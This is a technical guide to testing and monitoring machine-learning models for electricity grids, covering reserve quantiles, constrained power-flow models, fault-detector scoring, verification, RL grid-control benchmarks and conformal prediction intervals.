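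For the example operator, the 20/21 quantile is about 670 MW above the expected peak of 20,000 MW. The operator's 1,000 MW reserve reaches roughly the 99.4% quantile, which would be the cheapest choice if a shortage cost about 160 times as much as a surplus. If managers think the ratio is 20, the reserve is either too large or also meant to cover plant failures, as it is in this example.

The formula changes slightly if the operator pays for every megawatt of reserve, used or not. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) shows that the best quantile is then 1 − *c*ᵣ/*c*ₛ, where *c*ᵣ is the cost of reserve and *c*ₛ the cost of a shortfall. If a shortfall costs 20 times as much as reserve, the best quantile is exactly 95%.

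A single reserve for the whole day has to cover the worst hour. If hourly errors were independent, load would exceed at least one of 24 hourly 95% forecasts on about 71% of days. Real errors are correlated, so the figure is lower, but still above 5%. To account for this, *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* generates many possible load paths, finds the largest shortfall in each and takes the quantile of those shortfalls.

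Developers should also train the model to forecast the median, so that dispatchers can see how much of a high forecast is margin. Extreme quantiles need long records, because a year of daily peaks contains about 18 values above the 95% quantile but only three or four above the 99% quantile.

### Building in physical constraints

A model for optimal power flow can produce solutions that violate the laws of physics or the grid's limits unless developers prevent it. *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) reviews the main ways to do so.

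| Design | Errors it excludes | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained: the model predicts plant outputs directly | None | Imbalances and broken limits |
| Penalty: training adds a cost for breaking limits | None with certainty | Broken limits, especially in unfamiliar conditions |
| Completion: the model predicts some values and solves the grid equations for the rest | Power imbalance, if the equations solve | Overloaded lines and generators |
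| Projection: software moves the prediction to the nearest point within the limits | Breaches of the limits supplied to it | Wrong inputs, wrong limits and unnecessary cost |

Liu and colleagues trained models on ordinary conditions in a 118-node network, then tested them under heavy load with changed limits. With simplified grid equations, an unconstrained neural network's average error in plant output rose from 0.7% to 78%. Models trained with penalties for breaking limits still broke them by similar amounts. Only projection and a method that hands failed cases to a conventional solver kept violations low. Both methods received the new limits, while the penalties reflected the old ones, so better learning does not explain all of their advantage. But an operator's limits also change, so a method that can take in new ones is more useful.

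This protection adds computing time. On a 300-node network, projection took about 11 milliseconds per case, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for the model it corrected. With the full equations, the solver method took about 1.6 seconds and still failed in 108 of 1,000 cases. The learned model's output needed the solver in every test case.

Averages can hide the remaining errors. On the 300-node network, a linear regression came within 0.003% of the lowest cost but broke network limits. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) points out that errors at different nodes can cancel out. For example, a 10 MW surplus in one town can offset a 10 MW shortage in another. If the town with the shortage has no generator, operators may have to disconnect customers there.

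Constraints help less with load forecasting because no physical law determines how much electricity customers will want tomorrow. Developers can require regional forecasts to add up to the system total, but all the forecasts could still be too low.

### Keeping records and a baseline

Data provenance is the record of where data came from and what people did to them. The 2026 benchmark *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* shows why it matters. Adding recorded weather made all seven models in the benchmark worse, but quality checks suggested that the weather recorded for the test period probably did not match the actual weather. Without those checks, a reader might have concluded that weather barely affects household demand in a hot city.

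Load data need a version label as well. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) describes European load figures that operators report within an hour and then revise as much as three months later. A model trained on revised figures will receive provisional ones once it is deployed.

Developers should keep enough to rebuild the model and repeat its test:

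| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Measurements | Source, retrieval date, units, time zone, and whether values are provisional or final |
| Weather forecasts | Values as received, with start and publication times |
| Corrections | Original value, new value, method and reason |
| Simulations | Tool version, grid model, assumed faults and failed cases |
| Model | Code, weights, settings, random seed, training dates and version number |

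Time zones need a separate check. Dehghan and colleagues found that their solar readings and weather data were apparently an hour apart. Correcting this improved the results of a simple physical check but made the machine learning models slightly worse, probably because they had learned the constant offset. A good model score is therefore weak evidence that the timestamps are right.

Finally, developers should keep a simple baseline model, trained on the same dates and tested on the same days as the main model. In Liu and colleagues' tests under ordinary conditions, no other method beat linear regression on all four measures of accuracy, cost, violations and speed on any of the three networks. The example operator can use its fallback regression as the baseline.

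## Testing a model before it goes into service

Developers test a model many times while they build it. Before the model goes into service, the operator should test it separately on data the developers have not used, with pass marks set in advance. If the model fails and the developers use the test data to improve it, the operator needs new data for the next test.

A sensible order starts with cheap tests on past data and ends with expensive ones on real equipment:

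| Test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past periods | Typical errors, and how often the reserve would have run out | Behaviour in conditions that never occurred |
| Separate scores for peaks, holidays, extreme weather and outages | Weaknesses that the average hides | Reliable error rates for groups with few days |
| Corrupted and missing inputs | Whether bad data lead to a believable wrong answer | Faults that nobody thought to imitate |
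| Worst-case small input changes | How far the output can move within measurement error | How often such a combination occurs |
| Unseen grid layouts | Reliance on the layouts in the training records | Behaviour in every possible layout |
| Simulation with the real control software or hardware | Delays, mistakes in units and failed switches to the fallback | Errors in the simulator itself |

### Replaying the past and scoring the difficult days

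In a replay, staff run the model on days after the training period, in date order, giving it only the information that was available at each deadline. They should also test the decision based on each forecast. The example operator would add its 1,000 MW reserve to each forecast and count the days on which load exceeded the total.

Staff should choose the groups for separate scores before they see any results, so that nobody can pick groups that flatter the model. The groups that matter most are small, like the 15 very cold days from three cold spells in the earlier example. Suppose the size of the error varies between such days with a standard deviation of 600 MW. The standard error of the average is about 155 MW if all 15 days are independent, but about 350 MW if the days within a spell share the same error. In the second case, a model that misses by 700 MW on average may be no better than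 a regression that misses by 1,000 MW. Comparing the two models day by day helps, because the same weather error affects both.

Separate scores are just as important for fault detectors, which can miss a fault and leave it on the grid, or trip falsely and disconnect healthy equipment. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt line with two circuits. Each simulation lasted one second, and the detectors examined a 20-millisecond window of voltages and currents every 2.5 milliseconds. The researchers used all windows from a given simulation for either training or testing, not both. They then set each detector's threshold on validation data to miss the fewest faults while giving false trips in no more than 0.1% of fault-free windows.

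| Detector | Windows missed in established faults | First windows of a fault missed | Simulations with a false trip after the fault cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.007% | 2.1% | 11.3% |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.008% | 10.8% | 12.7% |
| Logistic regression | 1.99% | 29.3% | 16.8% |
| Simple rule using unbalanced current | 38.3% | 99.97% | 19.1% |

All three learned detectors scored above 0.999 out of 1 on AUC, a common measure of how well a detector ranks faults above normal conditions. But logistic regression missed about 280 times as many windows in established faults as the decision trees did. False trips occurred in 0.12% to 0.16% of windows after a fault had cleared. Because each simulation contains several hundred overlapping windows, at least one in nine simulations had a false trip. Engineers should ask for the false-trip rate per event, since a single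 false trip may disconnect a line.

The ranking of the detectors also depends on how many false trips the operator will accept. With a limit of one in 10,000 windows, the neural network missed 0.04% of windows in established faults and the trees missed 0.2%. With a limit of one in 100,000, the network missed 3.1% and the trees 1.6%. An operator should therefore set the limit before comparing products. It should also measure false trips again on the test data, because 17 of the 60 thresholds in this experiment produced more false trips there than the limit allowed, up to 1.9 times as many.

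The experiment doesn't show that learned detectors beat existing protection, because the simple rule is not a complete conventional relay and gets almost no signal from a balanced three-phase fault. The simulations contained no harmless disturbances, such as the surge of current when a transformer is switched on, so false trips could be more common in practice. In their 2025 review of 119 studies, Oelhaf and colleagues recommended including such disturbances in tests. They also found that 23.5% of the studies reported only general statements of accuracy.

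### How many dangerous cases an N-1 screening test needs

An N-1 screening model makes its worst error when it classes a dangerous failure as safe. Overall accuracy hides this error because dangerous failures are rare. On a grid with 10,000 elements, perhaps ten single failures would cause an overload at a given moment, so a model that classed every case as safe would be 99.9% accurate. The test should report the share of dangerous cases the model missed. It should also report the share of all cases the model flagged, because a model can avoid every miss by flagging everything.

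Suppose the model misses none of *n* dangerous cases. Its true miss rate *p* may still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 dangerous cases without a miss. If the model misses one case, it takes about 4,700 cases, and if it misses two, about 6,300.

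If each pass contains ten dangerous failures, staff need 300 passes, or three million full calculations, to collect 3,000 of them. Even then, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. A model that checks this grid every five minutes screens 2,880 dangerous failures a day, and at that rate it would miss about three.

The 3/*n* rule breaks down when the cases are nearly identical. Three hundred passes at five-minute intervals cover only 25 hours. The same ten failures might stay dangerous throughout, while load and generation change slowly. A model that receives almost the same inputs gives almost the same answer, so a correct answer at 14:05 adds little evidence to a correct answer at 14:00. In the extreme case, the 3,000 results amount to ten independent ones, and the upper bound on the miss rate is about 26% instead of 0.1%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 30%, because it is less exact for so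 few cases.)

When cases come in groups of *m* and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, survey statisticians calculate the effective number of cases as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the total number of cases. For ten groups of 300, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces 3,000 cases to about 97 and raises the bound to about 3%. If there were no misses, staff can't use them to estimate ρ, but they can get a rough idea from a related quantity, such as the model's error in predicting how heavily each line is loaded.

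A better test draws its cases from different seasons, load levels, generation patterns and layouts, and counts repeated failures in similar conditions as one. Simulation can supply extra cases, but the bound then applies to the simulated mix of conditions.

In the 2026 fault-detection experiment, each detector made 10.4 million predictions, but these came from only 9,022 simulated faults, and Oelhaf and colleagues did not treat overlapping windows as independent. The trees and the neural network detected every fault in the timing test within 40 milliseconds. By the 3/*n* rule, this supports a failure rate below roughly 1 in 3,000 for similar faults on that simulated line, but not a rate of one in millions.

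### Bad data and worst-case inputs

Staff can reuse the replay to test how the model responds to bad data. They corrupt one input at a time by freezing it, deleting it, shifting it by a few degrees, delaying it by an hour or sending it in the wrong unit. For each fault, they record the size of the model's error and whether the software raised a warning or switched to the fallback.

A stuck reading is harder to notice once the software averages it with others. Suppose the example operator's load rises by 360 MW for each 1°C fall in temperature, and the model uses the average of six weather stations. If one station sticks at a reading 10°C too warm, the average is about 1.7°C too warm and the forecast is 600 MW too low. A forecaster might not notice an error of 3% of load, but it uses more than half the reserve.

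Damaging one input at a time, like N-1 screening, misses the effects of simultaneous failures. A model with 50 inputs has 1,225 possible pairs, so staff should concentrate on inputs that could fail together, such as measurements from two stations that share a communication link. Published research offers little guidance. Oelhaf and colleagues found in their 2025 review that few studies of protection models tested the models with noisy measurements, and that missing data remained largely unexplored.

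Adding random errors to the inputs is also a poor way to find the worst combination of small changes. Suppose a forecast uses 24 hourly temperatures, each of which may be wrong by up to 1°C and moves the forecast by 15 MW per degree. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and 1,000 random trials would rarely move the forecast by more than 150 MW. If all 24 are wrong by 1°C in the same direction, the forecast moves by 360 MW. Developers can search for such combinations with an adversarial input test, which calculates how the output responds to each input, moves every input slightly in the harmful direction, and repeats.

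Staff then have to judge whether the worst combination could occur. A uniform one-degree error is common in weather forecasts. Errors that alternate between too warm and too cold every hour are very unlikely to arise naturally, but an attacker with access to the temperature feed could create them.

*Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to neural networks that choose which lines to switch off when wildfire risk is high. Such networks are attractive because an exact method takes more than 15 hours on a 118-node grid. The researchers looked for the loads and fire risks at which a network's choices would cut off the most demand, even after generators had adjusted as well as they could. The search always found larger losses than random sampling did. The largest loss it found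 is a lower bound on the worst case, since the search may have missed a worse combination.

### Proving limits with formal verification

Formal verification puts an upper bound on a model's error by proving that no input in a stated range can produce a larger one. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), alpha-beta-CROWN tries to prove that *F*(*x*) > 0 for every *x* in a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input. To check that the predicted flow on a line stays below the line's rating, an operator could define *F*(*x*) as the rating minus the flow that the network predicts.

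The verifier first builds a linear function that is never higher than *F* inside the box. If the lowest value of this function is above zero, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation for each part, because a linear function fits more closely over a smaller range. Suppose a line is rated at 500 MW and the highest flow the network can predict is 480 MW. The first calculation might show only that the flow stays below 540 MW, which is not enough. After a split, the bounds might be 495 MW for one half of the box and 510 MW for the other. Splitting the 510 MW half might give 490 and 498 MW, which would complete the proof. The verifier can instead find an input that breaks the limit, or run out of time without an answer.

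Power flow is hard to verify because its equations multiply voltages together, which loosens the linear bounds. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022), an early attempt, noted that problems with such terms tend to be "incomplete", so the verifier may not reach an answer. By 2025, *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* had verified networks for grids of 57 to 793 nodes. The proofs covered every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal values and bounded how far the predictions could fall outside the limits on generators, voltages and line flows.

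On the 793-node grid, one neural network broke no generator's limit on real power in 5,000 random test cases. But the verifier could prove only that any violation was below 38.86 per unit, or about 3,900 MW if one unit is 100 MW, as is usual for such test grids. Adding a penalty for the provable worst case during training lowered this bound to 4.11 per unit, or about 400 MW. The true worst case lies between zero and the bound. The random test limits violations to about 0.06% of cases for loads drawn in the same way, but only the proof limits their size.

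Some of the bounds were too loose to be useful, partly because the researchers stopped the verifier after 300 seconds on the larger grids. They also tested networks that predict the voltage at every node. For one of these networks, the special training reduced the bound on generator violations from 3,820 per unit, about 29 times the grid's total load, to 4.66. It also cut the bound on voltage violations from 53 to 0.35 per unit, which is still large, since grid voltages normally stay within about 0.1 of their nominal value. The 57-node grid was the only one for which the researchers proved that no predicted line flow would exceed its limit.

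Power flow has also become a standard problem for people who build verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark based on optimal power flow. The verifier starts from a pattern of loads with a known safe solution and has to determine whether small changes to those loads could make the neural network's errors exceed a tolerance for power balance, line flows, generator output or voltage. According to the benchmark's description, the changes do not exactly match physical laws.

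The competition also showed that verifiers can be wrong. On the main benchmarks, alpha-beta-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 problems and giving one result that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. NeuralSAT came fourth, solving 2,637 and giving 94 such results. An operator that relies on a proof should check it with a second verifier.

Even a correct proof covers only the model's calculation, for the stated range of loads and the grid data in the equations. If a line goes out of service, the equations change and the proof no longer applies. If a meter is stuck, the proof applies to the meter's false reading rather than the real load. On the 793-node grid, the voltages predicted by the specially trained network implied loads that differed from the actual ones by an average of 15.1% at individual nodes, so the proven flow limits described a different state from the one the grid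 would be in. The special training had increased this mismatch from 10.5%.

For a load forecast, developers can prove only narrower properties, for example that a one-degree change in temperature never moves the forecast by more than 500 MW. Another benchmark in the competition, from Collins Aerospace, includes networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last, and one of its properties is that the prediction moves in a consistent direction as an input changes. A utility could require something similar of a maintenance model, for example that a transformer's predicted life never rises when a harmful gas in its oil increases.

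### Unseen layouts and changed conditions

A screening or fault-detection model also needs a test on layouts that were not in its training data. Developers must therefore set aside all cases from certain layouts for testing instead of splitting the cases at random. In the 2026 fault-detection experiment, the researchers grouped the data by fault rather than by layout, so the training data almost certainly included all eight layouts. The decision trees missed between 0.001% and 0.017% of windows in established faults, depending on the layout. Oelhaf and colleagues warn that these results do not establish how the detectors would perform in other layouts.

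No test can cover every layout, but next year's maintenance schedule is a good place to start. Staff can test the model on the layouts that the planned work will create, then on the most likely failures during that work.

Operators may also want to know whether instability has become more common under new conditions, such as a season with more wind power. In *Learning to Test*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) developed a statistical test meant to detect such an increase without simulating the new cases. They used 12,852 simulated cases from a 39-node grid and trained the method on a mixture in which 5% were unstable. The test was designed to raise an alarm when the unstable share of new cases exceeded 5%. When none of the new cases was unstable, it raised a false alarm 10% of the time, the rate the researchers had chosen. When 20% were unstable, it failed to raise an alarm 1% of the time.

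A comparison method based on an ordinary classifier raised an alarm every time, even when no case was unstable. This result probably makes the method look worse than it was, because it compared the new cases with the 5% baseline and may have been responding to the improvement over that baseline. A simpler version of the researchers' own method did about as well as the full version on the grid data.

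The method assumes that unstable cases under the new conditions resemble those under the old ones. In the grid experiment, the researchers changed only the share of unstable cases, so the assumption held automatically. It could fail if a new layout caused a new kind of instability. Zheng and colleagues show that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because two systems can produce identical data under the old conditions and still differ in safety under the new ones. They accept that counting failures in simulations remains the reference method where it is feasible. An operator usually has time to run those simulations before a model goes into service.

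### Simulation with the real control system

In the last test, engineers connect the model to the real control software or equipment and simulate the grid. If the test includes physical devices, such as a relay that receives simulated voltages and returns trip signals, they call it hardware-in-the-loop testing. The test can reveal problems that do not appear when a model runs on stored files. In the 2026 fault-detection experiment, the learned detectors had median delays of 1.3 to 1.8 milliseconds, excluding the time for measurement filtering, communication, computing and opening the breaker.

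Staff can test a load forecasting model with a test copy of the energy management system. They can withhold the forecast at ten o'clock to see whether the regression takes over, send values in kilowatts instead of megawatts, or supply yesterday's file under today's name. None of these faults would affect the model's accuracy score in a replay.

A control agent needs a simulator much earlier, because replaying past records cannot test it properly. When an agent switches a line, it changes the flows that follow, but the records contain only what happened after the operators' own actions. RTE, the French grid operator, built a simulator called Grid2Op, the basis for the Learning to Run a Power Network contests in the early 2020s. Entrants chose their own inputs and small sets of actions, which made their methods hard to compare.

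*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors from grid operators in France, Britain and Germany, turned the simulator into a common benchmark. An agent has to keep a simulated grid running for a month in five-minute steps, through planned maintenance and, in the harder versions, random line failures. In some tasks the agent changes how lines and other equipment connect, and in others it adjusts generators and batteries. Its score is the share of the month that passes before the grid collapses.

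The table gives average scores for PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, choosing from 50 switching actions. The researchers also combined it with two written rules. One lets the agent act only when a line is above 95% of its capacity. The other adds a gradual return to the original layout once the lines are below that level.

| Simulated grid | Agent alone | Acts only above 95% | Also restores the layout |
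|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random failures | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random failures and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

The written rules improved every result, but the best average on the larger grids was still only about nine days. Even a score of 99% would be far too low for a real grid, because it would mean a collapse in about one month in 50 if the failed months ended halfway through on average. Agents trained on the smallest grid with penalties for overloads and lost load did poorly, and their overloads were more severe than those of agents trained without the penalties.

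These scores are a baseline and don't show the limits of control agents. The researchers used standard algorithms and allowed 48 hours of computing for each, so specialised or newer agents may do much better. The simulator is also easier than a real grid in some ways. It uses synthetic data, has at most 118 substations, and lets the agent connect equipment in ways that real substations may not allow. It also causes line failures at random instead of checking the failure of each line in turn. An operator considering an agent should therefore test it on a model of its own grid, with a full N-1 check after each switching action, before starting a live trial.

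## Checking each output while the model runs

A model that passed its tests can still produce a bad forecast when a sensor sticks or the weather is unlike anything in the test records. Operators therefore place conventional software between the model and the people or programs that use its output. This software can check whether the inputs were sound and the output is plausible, but it cannot check a forecast against the actual load, which is not yet known. It checks one output at a time, so operators need separate monitoring over weeks or months to find slow drift.

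The fictional operator with a 20,000 MW peak could run these checks each morning, before its staff commit plants at noon:

| Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|
| Weather and load data are present, recent and within range | Software drops one bad station, or switches to the fallback if several are bad |
| The day is inside the operating envelope | Software switches to the fallback |
| The combination of inputs resembles the training records | The duty forecaster reviews the forecast |
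| The forecast is complete and physically possible | Software switches to the fallback |
| The forecast is within 1,000 MW of the regression's | The duty forecaster chooses between them |
| The reserve covers the upper end of the prediction interval | The duty forecaster raises the reserve |

Software acts alone only where the failure is unambiguous. Only the duty forecaster can switch back to the model.

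### Bad and unfamiliar inputs

A range limit finds an impossible temperature such as 60°C, and a count of identical readings finds most stuck sensors. Neither finds a sensor that reads a few degrees too warm, so software should also compare each weather station with the median of the others. If healthy stations differ from that median with a standard deviation of 1.5°C, software that flags differences above 4.5°C would find the station in the earlier example, which stuck 10°C too warm and made the forecast 600 MW too low. It would usually miss a station that was 3°C too warm, an error that would lower the forecast by 180 MW.

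With six stations and hourly readings, this limit would also flag a healthy reading about once every two and a half days. Waiting for several flagged readings in a row removes most of these false alarms. CISA also recommends training staff to check AI outputs against separate sensor readings, such as temperature or voltage.

Each input can be normal while the combination is unlike any in the training records. A common measure of how unusual a combination is is the Mahalanobis distance, √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)), where *x* is today's set of inputs, *μ* is the average in the training records and *Σ* describes how the inputs vary together. Suppose the temperatures on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.9. If both days are 1.5 standard deviations warmer than average, the distance is about 1.5. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, the distance is about 6.7, because such a sudden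 change is rare.

A large distance is a reason for someone to check the forecast, though the forecast may still be accurate. But a small distance is only weak evidence that the forecast is right. During the 2020 lockdowns, for example, the error of EDF's uncorrected model rose about fivefold even though weather and calendar inputs looked normal.

### Limits on the output

Hard limits on a load forecast should be loose. A negative forecast is certainly wrong, but one above the record load may be correct. Software can check proposed plant outputs much more strictly, because they must add up to load plus losses, and the flow on every line can be calculated from them.

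The operator can make a finer check by comparing the neural network's forecast with the regression's. On ordinary days, the network's errors have a standard deviation of 400 MW, and the regression's about 625 MW. If the correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.6, the gap between the forecasts has a standard deviation of about 500 MW, so it will exceed 1,000 MW on about 17 days a year.

This comparison would miss the error that matters most in the example. In a cold snap, the network's forecast is typically 1,600 MW too low and the regression's is 1,000 MW too low, so they differ by only 600 MW. The temperature limit in the operating envelope has to catch this case.

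### Turning past errors into an interval

Split conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a prediction interval without assuming that the errors follow a normal curve. For an interval with 90% coverage, developers could:

1. train the model on one set of records
2. run it on 99 other days, called the calibration set, and note the absolute error on each
3. sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest
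4. use the 90th smallest as the half-width of the interval

This works because, if tomorrow is no different from the calibration days, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the 99 errors in the list. The true load falls inside the interval when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability. In general, for *n* calibration errors and a target miss rate *α*, the half-width is the ⌈(1 − *α*)(*n* + 1)⌉-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up.

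For the example operator, the 90th smallest error would be about 660 MW, so a forecast of 20,000 MW would have an interval from 19,340 to 20,660 MW.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that the guarantee holds for any model. A poor model gets a wide interval. But the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn. With only 99 errors in the calibration set, the coverage of one interval could easily be 85% or 95%.

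Very high coverage also requires long records. A 99.9% interval needs at least 999 calibration errors. With fewer, the list is too short to include the error that would set the interval's limits, so the interval is infinite. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses extreme value statistics to produce finite intervals at these levels. In its tests, these intervals had better coverage than ordinary conformal intervals at levels above 95%.

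### How a cold snap breaks the guarantee

The argument about ranks assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the 100 days would not change the probability of any pattern of errors. A cold snap violates this assumption. Suppose the 99 calibration days were mild, and during a cold snap the forecast is 1,600 MW too low on average, with the same spread of 400 MW. The interval of ±660 MW would contain the true load on only about 1% of the cold days.

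Adding cold days to the calibration set barely helps. If five of the 99 days have errors this large, those are the five largest errors in the list, and the 90th smallest rises only to about 775 MW. The interval could then have 90% coverage over the year and still miss on nearly every cold day.

Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, found this pattern in predictions of how many customers in US counties would lose power in storms. They calibrated 90% intervals on data from 2023 and tested them on data from 2024. The intervals covered 86.1% of outcomes overall, but 58.4% for floods and 47.6% for tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones caused far fewer outages in the calibration year, with 448 six-hour county records in 2023 compared with 1,783 in 2024.

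Calibrating separately for each type of hazard raised coverage for tropical cyclones to 79.2% and widened the intervals by 11% on average. Utilities could not have done this at the time, because the hazard labels came from reports written after the storms. The researchers also tried adding the training year to the calibration set, which reduced overall coverage to 79.1%. A model's errors on its own training records are unusually small, so including them makes the intervals too narrow.

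A load forecaster is better placed because it can group days by forecast temperature, which is available in advance. If the records contain 15 very cold days, the half-width of a 90% interval for such days would be the largest of the 15 errors. Even this interval would rest on little evidence if the days came from only three cold spells.

Coverage also varies in calmer years. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) built 90% intervals around the New York grid operator's published day-ahead forecasts, using 111,010 hours of data from January 2014 to August 2026. Yearly coverage ranged from 83.3% in 2016 to 93.4% in 2019.

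### Intervals that adapt after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the interval after each result. The software keeps a working miss rate *aₜ* and uses it in place of the target when it calculates the interval. It then updates the rate:

*aₜ*₊₁ = *aₜ* + *γ*(*α* − *mₜ*)

Here *mₜ* is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and *γ* is the step size. With a target *α* of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the working miss rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 10% however the data change.

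This is too slow for one sudden event. Suppose the example operator has a five-day cold snap with errors of 1,600 MW:

| Day of the cold snap | Working miss rate | Half-width | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 660 MW | Miss |
| 2 | 0.091 | 680 MW | Miss |
| 3 | 0.082 | 700 MW | Miss |
| 4 | 0.073 | 720 MW | Miss |
| 5 | 0.064 | 740 MW | Miss |

The real delay is a day longer, because the operator issues each forecast before that day's peak occurs. After the cold snap, the working miss rate takes 45 hits in a row to return to 0.1, so the intervals are widest in the mild weeks that follow.

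A larger step causes other problems. With a step of 0.1, one ordinary miss would lower the working miss rate to 0.01 and increase the half-width to about 1,030 MW. A second miss in a row would take the rate below zero, and the interval would have no limits. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that too large a step can make the intervals oscillate.

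The guarantee covers only long periods. Gibbs and Candès prove that after *T* forecasts the miss rate is within (max(*a*₁, 1 − *a*₁) + *γ*)/(*Tγ*) of the target, where *a*₁ is the starting rate. With the numbers above, this is 91/*T*. After a year of daily forecasts, the bound guarantees only that the miss rate is below about 35%. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target would take about 25 years. In their test on share prices, they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, so their good results are little evidence of how the method would perform during a five-day event.

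Later methods adjust the step automatically. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) also gives bounds for shorter periods. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compared six adaptive methods on 2,000 half-hourly readings of electricity demand in New South Wales. The methods had similar overall coverage, between 92.7% and 95%, but their longest runs of consecutive misses ranged from one to seven. An operator choosing among adaptive methods should compare runs of misses as well as coverage.

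All these methods widen the interval only after a miss. When forecasters can predict the weather, it is better to act on the forecast temperature. The example operator's −9°C limit triggers the fallback and the larger reserve before the first cold day.

### Calibrating to the decision instead of the interval

An outcome outside the interval does not always cause trouble. If load is 900 MW below the example operator's forecast, it falls outside the interval, but nobody runs short of power. An operator that sets its interval by coverage alone can therefore buy more reserve than it needs.

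*Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for wind power. With several wind farms, the interval becomes a set of possible combinations of output. Scheduling software finds the cheapest plan for plants and reserves that works for every combination in the set. A larger set gives a safer and usually more expensive plan.

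The method tries 40 set sizes on about 1,500 past cases. For each case and size, it computes the plan and checks whether the actual wind would have exceeded the reserves or overloaded a line. It then chooses the smallest set that keeps violations within the target. For a 5% target, the limit is 74 violations in 1,500 cases, after a small correction for the limited sample.

Enlarging the set can occasionally make a plan worse for a particular case, because the software rearranges the whole schedule. The method therefore counts a case as a violation at a given set size if it fails at that size or any larger one. With this correction, the expected violation rate stays within the target if past and future cases are exchangeable.

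The researchers tested the method on about 4,400 later cases. On a five-node network with a 95% target, one version met all the limits in 95.5% of cases, although the actual wind was inside the set in only 92.4%. The same model calibrated for coverage met the limits in 97.6% of cases and cost about 1% more. On a 73-node network, calibrating for coverage cost about 5% more on average, but one version of the new method fell just short of the 90% and 95% targets.

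These savings come from removing a margin that coverage-based calibration had added by accident. That margin might have helped in a storm, but the experiment can't show whether it would, because all the data came from the first five months of 2020. The targets are also too low for a real grid, since each plan covers 15 minutes and a 5% violation rate means about five violations a day. Stratigakos and colleagues recommend recalibrating periodically.

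### Sending doubtful N-1 cases to a full calculation

In N-1 screening, software can immediately check the fast model's output against a full power flow, a trusted calculation that shows whether an outage would overload a line. The difficulty is deciding which outages to check. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) proposes choosing some of them at random.

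Each time the grid's operating point changes, the method does the following:

1. A fast approximation gives every possible outage a danger score. Manoharan used a standard linear estimate of line flows, but a learned model could do the same job.
2. The software picks a random sample of outages, ignoring the scores, and runs a full power flow on each. This sample is the audit.
3. It looks for the highest score below which it can safely skip outages. Starting with the lowest scores, it raises the threshold step by step. At each step, it uses the audited outages below the threshold to calculate an upper limit on the share that would cause an overload. It stops when that limit exceeds the operator's budget.
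4. It runs a full power flow on every outage above the threshold and skips the unaudited ones below it.

The main experiments used a budget of 15% and a confidence of 90%, which means that, with at least 90% probability, no more than 15% of the outages below the threshold would cause an overload. The audit has already checked some of these outages, so the limit for the skipped ones alone is slightly higher, up to about 19%. Each audit samples the outages the operator faces at that moment, so the guarantee does not depend on past data or on the quality of the scores. Poor scores only increase the number of outages that need the full calculation.

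By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* bound, meeting a 15% budget requires auditing at least 15 outages and finding no overloads, and meeting a 5% budget requires auditing at least 45. If the software also chooses the size of the audit, the 15% budget requires 27. A small network may have too few outages to meet a strict budget this way, so the method then checks them all.

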